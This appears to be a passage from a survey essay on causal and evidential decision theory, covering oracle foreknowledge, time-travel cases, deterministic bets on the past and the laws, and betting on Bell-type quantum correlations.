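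Gallow objects with a story about Christmas Eve. Santa has left one gift for you and one for your sister. One contains a toy and the other a lump of coal. You have a sticker to put on either gift, and the sticker doesn't affect who opens which gift. The oracle announces that the gift you will put the sticker on contains the toy. You value getting the toy at 1 and getting coal at 0, and before the announcement you had no idea which gift held the toy. On Hitchcock's rule, putting the sticker on your own gift is worth 1 and putting it on your sister's is worth 0. If you are equally likely to choose either gift, orthodox CDT values both acts at ½, because the sticker doesn't move the toy.

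To support the orthodox answer, Gallow imagines that your sister has to choose, and that putting the sticker on her own gift would cost her $90. You can see into both boxes. Whichever box has the toy, you would think she was wasting her money by using the sticker. This argument resembles the one about the friend behind the opaque box in Newcomb's problem, and much the same people will find it persuasive. John Roberts, whose unpublished paper introduced Gallow to cases like this, thinks that using the sticker is a rational way to get the toy. He infers that using it causes Santa to have put the toy there. Gallow assumes that this is wrong. Someone who defines causation by what an agent can bring about might well side with Roberts.

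Gallow supposes that the choice happens independently of its causes, and then lets whatever depends on it change. If you had put the sticker on the other gift, Santa's gifts would therefore have stayed where they are, and the oracle's announcement might have been false. One could object that the oracle has already spoken, so the toy would have been in the other gift. But your choice helped to cause the announcement, so the choice is also part of your causal past, and you cannot hold all of that past fixed while supposing that you chose differently.

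### Stern and the fallen door

Stern accepts Hitchcock's advice in cases like the pauper's but finds that it fails when the oracle reports a common effect. In an example he credits to Nevin Climenhaga, a burglar will pick one of the 1,000 houses in a neighbourhood at random, break down its door if necessary, and steal what he can. A resident looks into an infallible crystal ball and sees that her front door will be down tomorrow morning. She could kick it down herself, but this would hurt her foot and would not deter the burglar.

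The door is a common effect of her kick and the burglar's choice of house. Once she knows that it will be down, learning that she kicked it makes a burglary much less likely, as learning that one child broke a window clears the other. Suppose that nobody else would break the door, that a burglary would cost her $10,000, and that the pain is as bad as losing $50. On Hitchcock's rule, the expected losses are

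- kick: $50 + 0.001 × $10,000 = $60
- don't kick: $10,000

so she should kick down her own door. But kicking it has no influence on which house the burglar picked.

Stern's solution is to treat the foreseen event as though something outside the graph had produced it. Instead of updating on the fact that the door will be down, she updates on an intervention that puts it down. The value of an act becomes

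Σ P(w | do(A), do(F)) × V(w)

The second intervention removes the arrows into the door, so the kick is no longer evidence about the burglar. Her chance of a burglary is one in a thousand whether or not she kicks the door. Kicking costs $60 on average and not kicking costs $10. Stern gets the answer he thinks causal theorists should give, although he takes no stand on whether it is right.

Stern rejects the premise that an agent should update on exactly what she has learned. The agent learned only that the door will be down, but Stern has her update on the claim that it will be down for reasons unconnected with her or the burglar. He defends this substitution with an idea he traces to the philosopher Frank Ramsey, that a choice is genuine only if it is independent of everything the agent already has evidence about. On his view, she may believe that her own kick could bring the door down, but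 she should disregard that possibility while she deliberates.

The revision is also useful in ordinary cases. Suppose smoking causes cancer only by blackening the lungs, and a test shows that a man's lungs are already black. If his only statistical model has a variable for the later state of his lungs but none for their present state, he has to enter the test result as a fact about the future. Stern's rule keeps that entry from creating a false connection between his choice and his genes.

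But orthodox CDT already gives the right answer about the door. Let b be the resident's credence that the burglar has picked her house. Her expected loss is b × $10,000 + $50 if she kicks the door and b × $10,000 if she does not, so she should not kick it, whatever the crystal ball shows. The example is therefore a problem for Hitchcock's rule and gives no reason to abandon the orthodox order of steps.

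### Gallow's defence of causal decision theory

Gallow argues that foreknowledge creates no new problem for CDT if we are careful about what would happen under each act. Suppose an agent is offered a bet on a fair coin that wins $100 on heads and loses $50 on tails, and an oracle reports that the coin will land tails. If we use the coin's 50% chances, betting has an expected value of 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $50 = $25, so CDT recommends a bet that the agent knows she will lose.

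Gallow rejects the premise that the probability of a result, if the agent did the act, always equals its chance given the act. Suppose you decline a bet on heads and the coin then lands heads. It seems certain that you would have won, though the chance beforehand was only 50%. We judge this by holding fixed whatever doesn't causally depend on the bet, including how the coin lands. The same principle makes betting on the oracle's coin a certain loss of $50. The toss comes after the decision to bet, so this restriction is based on causal dependence rather than dates.

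The principle doesn't settle the pauper's choice, because her survival does depend on the armour. For that case, Gallow adds the requirement that if an agent actually does something, what would happen if she did it is what does happen. This produces the formulas in which the advice changes at 20%. Gallow agrees that such advice is unsatisfactory, since a choice shouldn't become rational merely because the agent expects to make it. But ordinary predictions raise the same difficulty. If your fairy godmother has left a cake in whichever of two cities she predicted you would visit, CDT recommends going wherever you expect to go. If Death is waiting in the predicted city instead, CDT recommends going to the city you don't expect to visit, so its advice again depends on what you expect to do.

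Foreknowledge can produce this second pattern too. An agent must flip either a black coin, which has a two-thirds chance of heads, or a white one, which has a two-thirds chance of tails. The black coin wins her $90 on heads and loses her $90 on tails, and nothing depends on the white. The oracle reports that whichever coin she flips will land tails. If w is her credence that she will flip the black coin, its expected value is

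−90w + 30(1 − w) = 30 − 120w

dollars. She should avoid it when w is above 25% and flip it when w is lower. One may want to protest that the black coin is bound to land tails. Gallow answers that if she flips the white coin, the report was about that one and tells her nothing about how the black one would have landed.

So Gallow shows that the problem is old, but not that CDT handles it well. CDT still gives the pauper no advice she can use until she has predicted what she will do.

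Gallow's best argument against Stern is much simpler. An agent can take $1 or $100, and the oracle tells her that in ten minutes she will be $100 richer. On Stern's rule, she treats this gain as something an outside force has brought about. If she supposes that she takes the $1, she still ends up $100 richer, so the rule gives the two acts equal value, even though she obviously ought to take the $100.

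Stern responds in *The Chances of Choices* that his rule was never meant for an agent who is certain that the news is true because of the choice she is making. He argues that such an agent has no genuine choice and that the standards of rationality don't apply to her. He suggests that a choice is genuine only if its options have equal objective chances, such as 50% each for two acts. Evidence about an act's effects would usually make the chances unequal.

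This keeps the rule from giving bad advice, but only because it then gives no advice at all. The agent can reach for either sum, yet taking the $1 would seem to be a mistake. The example also counts against the fixed-past rule if that rule requires her to hold fixed the truth of a report as well as its wording. The report comes before the act, but treating its truth as settled makes her indifferent between $1 and $100.

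### Effingham on time travel

A time traveller can bring news from the future, or go back and try to act on what she knows of the past. Stern describes a case by Andy Egan in which an agent has a machine that can reach the Library of Alexandria just before it burned down. She can send fire engines to save all the books, or go herself and steal one. Egan thinks she should steal one, because history records that the library burned. Sending fire engines looks better if we judge by what they can normally do, and Egan presents the case as a counterexample to standard versions of CDT.

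Nikk Effingham instead concludes that in cases of time travel, causal theorists should act as evidential theorists do, but for causal reasons. In one of his examples, his future self appears, dying of radiation sickness, and reports that a nuclear war will kill everyone. The past cannot change, so he will someday travel back and make this report. Effingham thinks his friends should hypnotise him into believing that there had been a war, poison him with polonium and send him back, because the report would then be false and everyone else could live.

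Effingham adapts another case from the philosopher Daniel Nolan. You are at an archaeological dig where people keep whatever they find, and you want a certain statue more than you want your thumb. Tomorrow's newspaper, brought back from the future, reports that someone with one thumb will find it. Everyone at the dig seems to have both thumbs, but you have hedge clippers and could cut off one of yours. A causal theorist would normally refuse, since losing a thumb doesn't help anyone dig. Effingham thinks that cutting it off is rational.

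As Bourne and Caddick Bourne present it, his argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose that a healthy, determined man plans to travel to 1930 and kill his own grandfather. Nobody should bet on his succeeding, even at odds of ten million to one, because success is impossible.
2. So for the purposes of choice, we should accept that if he tried, he would fail. His gun might jam, or he might trip.
3. This may take an extraordinary coincidence. We should therefore count any possible outcome, however improbable, as closer to the actual world than an impossible one.
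4. Now suppose that you can trick an enemy into using a time machine, and that only a very improbable virus could stop him. Effingham argues elsewhere that most journeys into the past are impossible, and that the rest are wildly improbable.
5. If you tricked the enemy, then, the virus would kill him. If you didn't, it almost certainly wouldn't appear.
6. The virus depends on your trick, so you can use the trick to bring it about.

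Effingham values the enemy's death at 1,000 and the trick itself at −20, so tricking the enemy is worth 980 and leaving him alone is worth 0. Effingham admits that nothing physical connects the trick to the virus, but he thinks the counterfactual dependence between them either is causation or should replace it in decisions about time travel.

Bourne and Caddick Bourne answer that the argument relies on impossibility and doesn't carry over to the other cases. Given the newspaper report, you can't find the statue with both thumbs. But cutting off a thumb helps only if you would then find the statue, and somebody else with one thumb might find it instead. If we rule this out by holding fixed that everyone else has two thumbs, the report implies that you will find the statue and lose a thumb. You might as well start digging and wait to lose the thumb by accident. On Effingham's own account of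 dependence, your digging might even cause the accident.

This reply seems right about the thumb. It is a weaker objection to the idea that causal theorists should sometimes change their behaviour, as another of Bourne and Caddick Bourne's cases shows. Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem receives a record from the future showing how many boxes the agent takes. Bourne and Caddick Bourne think a causal theorist can still reasonably try to take both. If the million is there, some accident will prevent her from taking the second box, but at least she won't have turned down $1,000 on purpose.

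Let f be the chance of such an accident. The record depends on how many boxes she actually takes, so trying for both is worth

f × $1,000,000 + (1 − f) × $1,000

on average. That is below the $1,000,000 she would get by taking one box, unless an accident is certain. To recommend trying for both, she has to treat the contents as fixed even though her act influences them. Bourne and Caddick Bourne allow that a causal theorist could take one box for this reason. Their wider claim is that Newcomb problems can make a rational person look absurd without showing her to be irrational. This explains why neither side is moved by the other's taunts, but in this version the causal theorist has an ordinary causal reason to take one box.

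### Causal loops

The case of the nuclear war contains a causal loop. The traveller's report leads his friends to deceive him, and their deception leads him to make the report. A causal graph can't represent this, because it allows no loops.

Without that ban, the rule of multiplying each variable's probability given its parents can break down. Let R be whether the traveller reports a war and D whether his friends deceive him. Suppose that each matches the other with probability 0.9, and that each is the other's only parent. Then multiplying gives

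| | R = yes | R = no |
|---|---|---|
| D = yes | 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 | 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 |
| D = no | 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 | 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 |

These add up to 1.64, so they can't be probabilities. If the report and the deception always match, there are two consistent histories, one with both and one with neither, and the arrows don't determine how likely each is. If the friends instead resolve to deceive him exactly when he makes no report, while he reports a war exactly when they have deceived him, no history is consistent. This is a version of the bilking argument, and their plan would have to fail somehow.

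An intervention on D removes the arrow from R to D, which breaks the loop. The friends can then calculate what deceiving him would cause. But they have already heard the report, which is an effect of their choice in the remaining graph. They still have to decide whether to update on the report before supposing an act, as in orthodox CDT, or afterwards, as Hitchcock recommends.

The same loop appears in cases of foreknowledge without time travel whenever the agent lets the oracle's words influence her. In the sticker story, your choice helps to cause the announcement, and the announcement may affect where you put the sticker. Gallow considers what would happen if your choice didn't depend on its causes. Stern treats worlds where the foreseen event influences the choice as irrelevant to what is rational, because the agent isn't genuinely choosing in them.

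Timeless decision theory doesn't avoid the difficulty, because its graphs can't contain loops either. With a time machine, the arrows between physical events form a loop, and adding a logical node wouldn't remove it.

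## Choices under deterministic laws

Deterministic laws link an agent's choice to the past even when there is no predictor, oracle or time machine. Given the laws, the complete state of the world yesterday allows her only one choice today. If she had chosen differently, either the laws or yesterday's state would have been different.

In *Causal Counterfactuals without Miracles or Backtracking*, Gallow describes two claims that both seem true. The first is that if you had chosen differently, no law of nature would have been violated. The second is that the initial conditions of the universe would still have been the same. If the laws are deterministic, standard theories of counterfactuals have to deny one of these claims. Schwarz (2014) makes a similar point about control in *Decision-making under determinism*. An agent has no causal control over the past or the laws, yet together they logically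 settle what she will do, so she can't hold both fixed and still consider more than one act.

Under deterministic laws, an agent can hold the past fixed across her options only if she lets the laws vary slightly from one option to the next. This is usually harmless, because whether a neuron would have to break a law doesn't matter when she is deciding whether to carry an umbrella. But Arif Ahmed, in *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, presents bets in which it does matter.

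### Betting on the past

In the version of Ahmed's first case in *Causal Decision Theory is false*, Billie offers Suzie two bets on a proposition P:

| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | Wins $10 | Loses $1 |
| Bet 2 | Wins $1 | Loses $10 |

P is the proposition that yesterday's state of the world was such as to cause Suzie to take Bet 2 now. She believes that she is free to take either bet and that at every past time there was already a determining cause of whichever bet she takes. The paper calls this combination soft determinism.

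If she takes Bet 1, then yesterday's state did not cause her to take Bet 2, so P is false and she loses $1. If she takes Bet 2, P is true and she wins $1. She can work this out before she chooses, and EDT tells her to take Bet 2.

If she holds the past fixed, however, P is either true or false whatever she does. Let p be her credence in P. CDT then gives

- Bet 1: 10p − (1 − p) = 11p − 1
- Bet 2: p − 10(1 − p) = 11p − 10

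Bet 1 is $9 better for every value of p. This is the dominance argument for taking both boxes, applied to a case where the recommended act is certain to lose money. Ahmed concludes that CDT is false.

A committed two-boxer can defend taking Bet 1. When Suzie takes it and loses $1, she can say that she would have lost $10 by taking Bet 2. But she could have lost that $10 only if a law of nature had failed, whereas taking both boxes and finding the million in Newcomb's problem requires only that the predictor made a mistake.

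Some doubt about the temporal restriction does not help Suzie much. Let r be her credence that her choice influences whether P is true. If it does, Bet 2 is better by $2, and if not, Bet 1 is better by $9. CDT therefore recommends Bet 2 only when r is above 9/11, or about 82%. The corresponding threshold for taking one box in Newcomb's problem is about 0.1%.

The correlation between her bet and P passes the tests that separated the predictor from the gene for chewing gum. If she let a coin choose her bet, the past would also have determined how the coin landed, and P would still be true exactly when she took Bet 2. And nobody could find out that P was true and then get her to take Bet 1. So on Price's agency theory, P looks like something she can bring about.

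P is also a claim about yesterday, so anyone who wants to exempt it from the fixed-past rule has to say which facts about yesterday the rule covers. Someone might want the exemption because they suspect that P is only a roundabout way of describing what she does now, which would explain why Bet 2 seems so obviously right.

### Betting on the laws

Ahmed's companion case concerns a scientist who is almost certain of a deterministic theory, L. As Williamson and Sandgren (2021), in *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory*, describe it, she has to end a paper by either endorsing L or denying it, and cares only about being right. She should obviously endorse it. Yet if CDT uses Lewis's small miracles to work out what would have happened, it never prefers endorsing L to denying it. There are two situations to consider in which L is true:

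- She in fact endorses L. For her to have denied it after the same past, a miracle would have had to break L. L would then have been false, and her denial correct.
- She in fact denies L. For her to have endorsed it after the same past, a miracle would again have had to break L, and her endorsement would have been wrong.

Suppose she is 90% confident of L and equally likely to endorse or deny it, whether or not it is true. Suppose also that if L is false, it would have been false whatever she wrote.

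| Actual situation | Credence | If she endorsed L | If she denied L |
|---|---|---|---|
| L is true and she endorses it | 45% | Right | Right |
| L is true and she denies it | 45% | Wrong | Wrong |
| L is false | 10% | Wrong | Right |

Endorsing L has a 45% chance of being right and denying it has a 55% chance, so under CDT she should deny a theory she is 90% sure is true. This problem arises because CDT holds the past fixed, which makes the truth of L depend on what she writes.

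### What would have been different?

The two cases give different results depending on what an agent thinks would have changed if she had acted otherwise.

| What would have been different | Betting on the past | Betting on the laws |
|---|---|---|
| The laws | Bet 1 | Denying L is at least as good |
| The past | Bet 2 | Endorse L |
| Neither (she imagines an impossible world) | Bet 1 | Endorse L |

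Cian Dorr and Jeremy Goodman defend the view that if someone had chosen differently, the laws would have been the same but the past would have differed in tiny ways, such as a slightly different arrangement of atoms. Albert and Loewer's physics also allows such microscopic differences. *Fixing the Past and the Laws*, a commentary on Ahmed's book, notes that combining Dorr's view with CDT leads to the choices Ahmed prefers. Ahmed objects that the dependence this reply relies on isn't causal. If he is right, the reply keeps the temporal restriction on the word "cause" but gives up the fixed-past rule.

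It also fails when the bets change slightly. Williamson and Sandgren imagine a historian of the universe who is certain of determinism and almost certain that the universe was once in a particular state, H. If the past varies with her choice, H would have been false had she denied it, so she does no worse by denying it. In *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, Kment rewords Suzie's proposition to be about what the laws, whatever they are, would produce from yesterday's actual state. Dorr's view keeps the laws the same, so this proposition has the same truth value whichever bet she imagines taking, and Bet 1 again looks $9 better.

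Williamson and Sandgren prefer to hold both the past and the laws fixed by using impossible worlds, an idea they take from Daniel Nolan. In such a world, the laws and everything before the moment of choice are the same as in ours, but the agent does something that they jointly rule out. Reasoning about an impossible world need not lead to nonsense if we keep the impossibility small. A world where Hobbes secretly squared the circle is much more like ours than one where every statement is true. The scientist can then ask what would happen if she denied L while L remained true, and see that she would be wrong.

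They also offer a way to avoid impossible worlds by treating L as a claim about the actual world. If L actually holds, that claim would have been true of our world even if a miracle had led her to write something else. Either method gives the right advice about L, but neither helps Suzie, because Bet 1 dominates once P stays the same whatever she does.

### Elga's proof

*Confession of a causal decision theorist* (Elga 2021) shows that adjusting the counterfactuals in the usual ways can't deal with both kinds of case. The proof covers every theory that values an act by supposing that the agent does it and then averaging the values of the possible outcomes. EDT, Lewis's theory and Gibbard and Harper's are all of this type, though they differ on what supposing an act involves.

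Let D be the proposition that certain deterministic laws hold, and let the agent be more than 50% confident of it. H is the proposition that the world at the first moment of 1900 was in a state from which those laws would lead to her raising her hand now. She faces two problems:

- In the first, she raises her hand to endorse D and keeps it down to deny it. She cares only about being right, so she should raise it.
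- In the second, she very much wants H to be true and would slightly prefer to keep her hand down. By the reasoning that favours two boxes, she should keep it down, because she can't affect the state of the world in 1900.

Write P(X | raise) for her probability of X when she supposes that she raises her hand, however her theory works this out, and P(X | down) for the alternative. The proof can be put as follows:

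1. To get the first problem right, a theory needs P(D | raise) > P(not D | down).
2. To get the second right however much she cares about H, it needs P(H | raise) ≤ P(H | down).
3. If she raises her hand and D is true, H must be true. So P(D | raise) ≤ P(H | raise).
4. If she keeps it down and H is true, D must be false. So P(H | down) ≤ P(not D | down).
5. Steps 2, 3 and 4 imply that P(D | raise) ≤ P(not D | down), which contradicts step 1.

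Elga also proves that the agent can't hold both the past and the laws fixed if her credence in D is above 50%. Holding both fixed here means keeping the same credences in H and D whichever act she supposes. If she did that, steps 3 and 4 would imply that P(D) ≤ P(H) ≤ 1 − P(D), so P(D) could be at most 50%.

Elga considers several ways out without choosing between them. Adam Bales has some sympathy with the idea that an agent influences the laws, if laws merely summarise what happens. That would leave the past fixed but make it reasonable to deny L. Alternatively, an agent might hold fixed whichever she is betting on, the laws or the past. McNamara's (2024) *Causal decision theory, context, and determinism* develops a version of CDT that accounts for how counterfactuals vary with context. Elga worries about any approach of this kind because a single choice might combine both bets, and it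 isn't obvious what the agent should hold fixed then.

### Joyce's reply that there is no decision

Joyce defends CDT by denying that Suzie faces a real decision. *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision* (Sandgren and Williamson 2020) reports his view that when each state in a decision problem allows only one act, the agent is engaged in "an epistemic exercise, not an agential one". On his view, she is trying to find out what she will do.

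This still leaves some choices in a deterministic world. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella can divide the possibilities into rain and no rain, and neither settles what she does. But Suzie can't leave out what the past determines, because her winnings depend on it. Joyce's reply therefore keeps both CDT and the temporal restriction but applies them to fewer problems.

Sandgren and Williamson ask why caring about what the past determines should take away a choice that the agent would otherwise have. They also describe a case in which P, Q and R each rule out one of three acts:

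| | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act A | 100, but ruled out | 0 | 0 |
| Act B | 10 | 0, but ruled out | 10 |
| Act C | 10 | 10 | 0, but ruled out |

Each state leaves two acts available, so the agent has a decision to make even by Joyce's standard. Act A can never lawfully produce anything, while B and C always produce 10. Yet ordinary CDT recommends A if she is confident enough of P. Calling the problem a non-decision doesn't explain why she should avoid A.

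Joyce also said that agents who are confident but not certain that determinism is true should evaluate their options on the assumption that it is false. Kment tests this with a choice between two bets. A bet on determinism wins $1,000,000 if determinism is true and nothing if it is false. A bet on indeterminism loses $1,000,000 if determinism is true and wins $1 if it is false. By Joyce's reasoning, someone who is nearly certain of determinism should bet on indeterminism, risking $1,000,000 to win $1. This seems a strong reason to look for a theory that can be used to evaluate options in deterministic cases.

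### Leaving out what the laws forbid

Sandgren and Williamson's own theory, Selective Causal Decision Theory, adds a step to Lewis's. Before evaluating an act A, the agent leaves out every dependency hypothesis under which she knows that doing A would violate the laws. She then rescales her credences in the others:

U(A) = Σ P(K | not X) × V(A & K), summed over every K

Here X is the proposition that one of the excluded hypotheses is true. Suzie excludes P when she evaluates Bet 1 and excludes its denial when she evaluates Bet 2. Bet 1 has a value of −$1 and Bet 2 has a value of $1, so she takes Bet 2. If she combines this theory with impossible worlds, or with the reading on which L is about the actual world, she also gets the right advice about endorsing L.

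The same step deals with a bet that mentions neither the past nor the laws. You win $100 if you do not actually take the bet, lose $10 if you do, and get nothing for declining. If b is your credence that you will take it, CDT can assign it the value

−10b + 100(1 − b) = 100 − 110b

dollars and recommend it whenever b is below about 91%. Selective CDT leaves out the impossible win and tells you to decline.

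Sandgren and Williamson consider their theory causal because it excludes outcomes that would break a law of nature, not outcomes that an act makes unlikely. In Newcomb's problem, they still recommend taking both boxes, since a person can take both and find the million without breaking any law. Solomon, in *Causal Decision Theory, Two-Boxing, and Deliberation-Compatibilism*, doubts that the theory can support two-boxing in every version of the problem.

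Suzie can accept the theory and still use "cause" in the ordinary way, denying that her choice causes anything about yesterday. Causation therefore remains limited to effects on the future. But she breaks the fixed-past rule, because she evaluates Bet 1 as though P were false and Bet 2 as though P were true, instead of holding P's truth value fixed across both.

It is also unclear how confident she must be that an outcome would break a law, since Sandgren and Williamson do not say. Suppose she is only 99% sure that the past determines her bet in the way described. If the theory requires certainty, it recommends Bet 1. If high confidence is enough, it recommends Bet 2. If it requires knowledge, the answer depends on what she knows.

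Kment presents a harder case for them by adding a coin that someone tossed yesterday, with a 60% chance of tails. Bet 1 now wins $1 if P is true or the coin landed heads, and Bet 2 wins $1 if P is true and the coin landed tails. Taking Bet 1 means that P is false, so it has a 40% chance of winning. Taking Bet 2 means that P is true, so it has a 60% chance. But Suzie could lawfully win or lose either bet, so, as Kment understands the theory, it excludes no outcomes. With credence p in P, the values are

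- Bet 1: 0.6p + 0.4
- Bet 2: 0.6p

and the theory recommends the worse bet. It could avoid this by treating each combination of P and the coin as a separate state. However, Sandgren and Williamson's states specify only how the outcomes depend on the acts.

### Kment's combination of the two rules

Kment thinks that causal decision theorists have misunderstood why causation matters to choice. Suppose that pressing a button would make the world better, but Mary is certain to press another button shortly afterwards with the same result. Pressing yours would cause the improvement, yet you have no reason to press it. According to Kment, what matters is which facts your decision doesn't affect. You should hold all of those facts fixed, including the laws, and ask what would follow from each act.

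Under determinism, the unaffected facts are compatible with only one act. Kment therefore has the agent evaluate each act on the assumption that they are compatible with it. This leads to a mixture of EDT and CDT:

U(A) = w × E(A) + (1 − w) × C(A)

E(A) is act A's value according to EDT if unaffected facts determine the agent's choice, and C(A) is its value according to CDT if they do not. The weight w is the agent's credence that these facts determine her choice, given that they are compatible with A. Suzie is certain of determinism, so w is 1 and she takes Bet 2.

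In Newcomb's problem, someone who is certain that the past and the laws determine her choice should take one box, and someone who is certain that they don't should take both. For anyone in between, a little arithmetic shows how much Kment's theory favours one-boxing. Suppose that the agent is equally likely to make either choice and that the predictor is right 99% of the time whether or not determinism is true. If d is her credence that unaffected facts determine her choice, then w = d/(2 − d) for both acts. Taking one box is better when

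979,000w > 1,000(1 − w)

This is true whenever d is above about 0.2%, so she should take both boxes only if she is almost certain that nothing determines her choice.

One objection is that tiny differences can matter too much. Suppose the agent begins with a 50% credence that the million is there, and is certain that the past gave one of her acts a 99.99% chance without determining it. Taking one box is then worth $500,000 and taking both is worth $501,000. If she becomes certain that the past determines her act, the values jump to $990,000 and $11,000, respectively. Kment answers that her credence that the million is there, given that an act is compatible with the unaffected facts, jumps in the same way. This explains the change, but someone who finds the change implausible may take it as a reason to reject the condition that produces it.

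The chewing-gum case seems more damaging. If an agent is certain of determinism, Kment's theory agrees with EDT, so it implies that she should avoid the gum unless the tickle defence works for her. Sandgren and Williamson's theory permits her to chew it, since she doesn't know that either act would break a law.

Kment keeps the usual direction of causation, from earlier to later. If there is no backward causation, an agent's decision doesn't affect the past or the laws. But under determinism, dates alone don't determine which possible worlds she should consider. "The laws hold, and the world was in this state yesterday" and "the laws hold, and the world will be in that state tomorrow" can be true in exactly the same worlds. Kment holds that her decision doesn't affect the first statement, but allows that it may affect the second, because the second is partly about the future.

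## Quantum correlations and backward causation

Physicists regularly produce correlations between distant events that have no agreed causal explanation, and some of the proposed explanations involve influence on the past. People can bet on these correlations, which makes them a more realistic test of what CDT recommends when the direction of causation is in doubt. Newcomb's problem and crystal ball cases, by contrast, rely on devices that nobody has built.

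### The game behind Bell's theorem

Alice and Charlie play as a team from opposite sides of the world. They may agree on a strategy beforehand. In each round, each receives a random bit, 0 or 1, and answers with a bit before any signal could pass between them. If both inputs are 1, they win if their answers differ; otherwise, they win if their answers match.

Suppose they carry instructions that fix an answer to each input. To win every round, the instructions would have to meet four conditions:

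1. Alice's answer to 0 = Charlie's answer to 0
2. Alice's answer to 0 = Charlie's answer to 1
3. Alice's answer to 1 = Charlie's answer to 0
4. Alice's answer to 1 ≠ Charlie's answer to 1

The first three conditions make all the answers the same, which contradicts the fourth. Any set of instructions therefore fails for at least one of the four equally likely pairs of inputs, so the players win at most 75% of rounds. Switching between sets of instructions at random doesn't help, because each set has the same limit.

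They can do better with entangled particles, which quantum theory describes by a single joint state even when they are far apart. Each player takes one particle from a pair, lets the input decide which of two measurements to make, and gives the result as the answer. With the best measurements, they win about 85.4% of rounds:

| Inputs | Both answer 0 | Both answer 1 | Alice 0, Charlie 1 | Alice 1, Charlie 0 |
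|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one is 0 | 42.7% | 42.7% | 7.3% | 7.3% |
| Both are 1 | 7.3% | 7.3% | 42.7% | 42.7% |

The players can't use this to send messages. In both rows, Alice answers 0 half the time (42.7% + 7.3%), so she can't learn anything about Charlie's input from her results. The correlation shows up only when they compare their answers later.

The physicist John Bell proved in 1964 that a limit like the 75% follows from three assumptions: the particles carry information from their source, this information is independent of which measurements the players choose, and nothing that happens to one particle affects the other. Experiments have exceeded the limit, so at least one of these assumptions is false.

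### Cavalcanti's game show

Cavalcanti (2009) argues in *Causation, decision theory, and Bell's theorem* that CDT makes the same assumptions as the theories that Bell ruled out. In his version of the game, the host, Bob, offers Alice a choice between $1,000 and a chance to play for $1,000,000. She plays by pressing a red or a green button on each of a long row of boxes, while Charlie presses buttons at random on a matching row in another city. Each box releases a marble marked +1 or −1. Alice wins the million if the marbles match the winning pattern in more than 85% of pairs, and almost everyone who has played before her has won.

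Bob explains that the marks were already on the marbles and depend on a forecast of which buttons the players would press. Opening a box to look destroys the marbles, so nobody can discover the forecast and then defy it.

Alice follows CDT and believes that she can't influence marks that are already there. Her probability for a pair of results a and b is then

Σ P(K) × P(a | Alice's button & K) × P(b | Charlie's button & K), summed over every K

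where each K is a hypothesis about what the boxes contain. Her credence in K doesn't depend on which buttons the players press, and once K is given, neither player's result depends on what the other does. This is also the formula for players who rely on shared instructions, so Alice can't expect to win more than 75% of rounds. She takes the $1,000.

Cavalcanti brings the case closer to Newcomb's problem by imagining a million closed boxes and an open one that contains $1,000. Alice may take one closed box, with or without the open one. If the predictor foresaw that she would take only a closed box, it also foresaw which one and put $1,000,000 there. If it foresaw that she would take the open box too, it put the million in a closed box at random. If Alice takes only a closed box and finds the million, she can't think it was there because she picked that box, unless she believes in backward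 causation. According to Cavalcanti, any box she might pick therefore has a one-in-a-million chance of containing the money under CDT. That gives a closed box an expected value of $1, although people who take only a closed box get $990,000 on average if the predictor is right 99% of the time.

The figure of $1 is based on Alice having no idea which box she will pick. If she is leaning towards box 3679, she should think the million is probably there, which gives that box a much higher expected value under CDT. But the open box adds $1,000 wherever the million is, so under CDT she should still take it.

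### Four readings of the same experiments

A causal theorist who knows about Bell's theorem may not believe Bob's story about the marbles. What she should believe about entangled particles instead is less clear. Cavalcanti considers four possibilities:

| Reading | Explanation of the correlation | Highest win rate CDT can expect |
|---|---|---|
| Acausal correlation | The results are correlated, but neither side influences the other | 75% |
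| Nonlocal causation | What happens to one particle influences the other across any distance | 85.4% |
| Superdeterminism | Past events cause both the players' choices and the particles' states | 75% |
| Retrocausality | The choice of measurement influences the particles' earlier states | 85.4% |

He is more confident in the 75% figure for superdeterminism than for acausal correlation. Quantum experiments rule out ordinary shared instructions, but all four readings are consistent with the observed frequencies, so repeating the experiments would not help us decide between them.

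This matters for CDT because Alice may keep refusing a profitable bet no matter how many payouts she sees. Suppose that a ticket costs 85 cents and pays $1 if the players win a round. If she gives 10% credence to the readings with a 75% limit and 90% to the others, she values the ticket at about 84 cents and refuses it. Such tickets pay 85.4 cents on average, but seeing them pay out can't change her credences, since every reading predicts the same payouts. Cavalcanti concludes that any credence above zero in superdeterminism causes this problem, because someone can always set the price closer to 85.4 cents.

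The argument works for small bets like this one but not for the game show. Cavalcanti compares Alice's average expected score with the score she needs for the million, but the prize depends only on whether she reaches that score. With the same credences, she has about a 90% chance of reaching it, so under CDT she should play.

A referee objected that people can ignore extremely unlikely hypotheses, such as that drinking a cup of tea will destroy the universe. Cavalcanti answered that an equally unlikely hypothesis about not drinking the tea cancels this one out, and that there are better reasons to take superdeterminism seriously. Under superdeterminism, no influence travels faster than light, as relativity seems to require. He also allows that causal theorists may accept the losses. The price each would pay for a ticket would then reveal her views about causation, which no experiment could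 test.

### Ahmed and Caulton's bets

In *Causal Decision Theory and EPR correlations*, Ahmed and Caulton (2014) argue that, under three of eight hypotheses about entanglement, CDT conflicts with both EDT and the experimental statistics. Like Cavalcanti, they think that any non-zero credence in one of these hypotheses is a strong reason to reject CDT. They concede that the conflict does not arise under the Many Worlds interpretation, in which every possible result of a measurement occurs in some branch of the universe.

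Their devices have three settings and display either "yes" or "no". Two devices on the same setting always agree, while devices on different settings agree only 25% of the time. Schwarz, in *Betting on collapse (EDC, ch.6)*, describes a bet from Ahmed's book that uses them. You choose two different settings, and then bet either that the displays will match, which pays $2 if you are right, or that they will differ, which pays $1. The expected values are

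- match: 0.25 × $2 = $0.50
- differ: 0.75 × $1 = $0.75

so you should bet that they will differ. Ahmed argues that CDT recommends otherwise:

1. The devices are causally isolated, so the chance of either reading does not depend on the other device's reading or setting.
2. Devices on the same setting always agree. If their readings are independent, this is possible only if each setting makes one reading certain.
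3. There are three settings and two readings, so at least two settings must have the same reading.
4. Your credences in a match, added up over the three pairs of settings, therefore come to at least 100%, and at least one of them is a third or more.
5. For that pair, betting on a match is worth at least 67 cents and betting on a difference at most 67 cents.

In the experiments, the three figures add up to only 75%, since each pair of settings produces a match 25% of the time.

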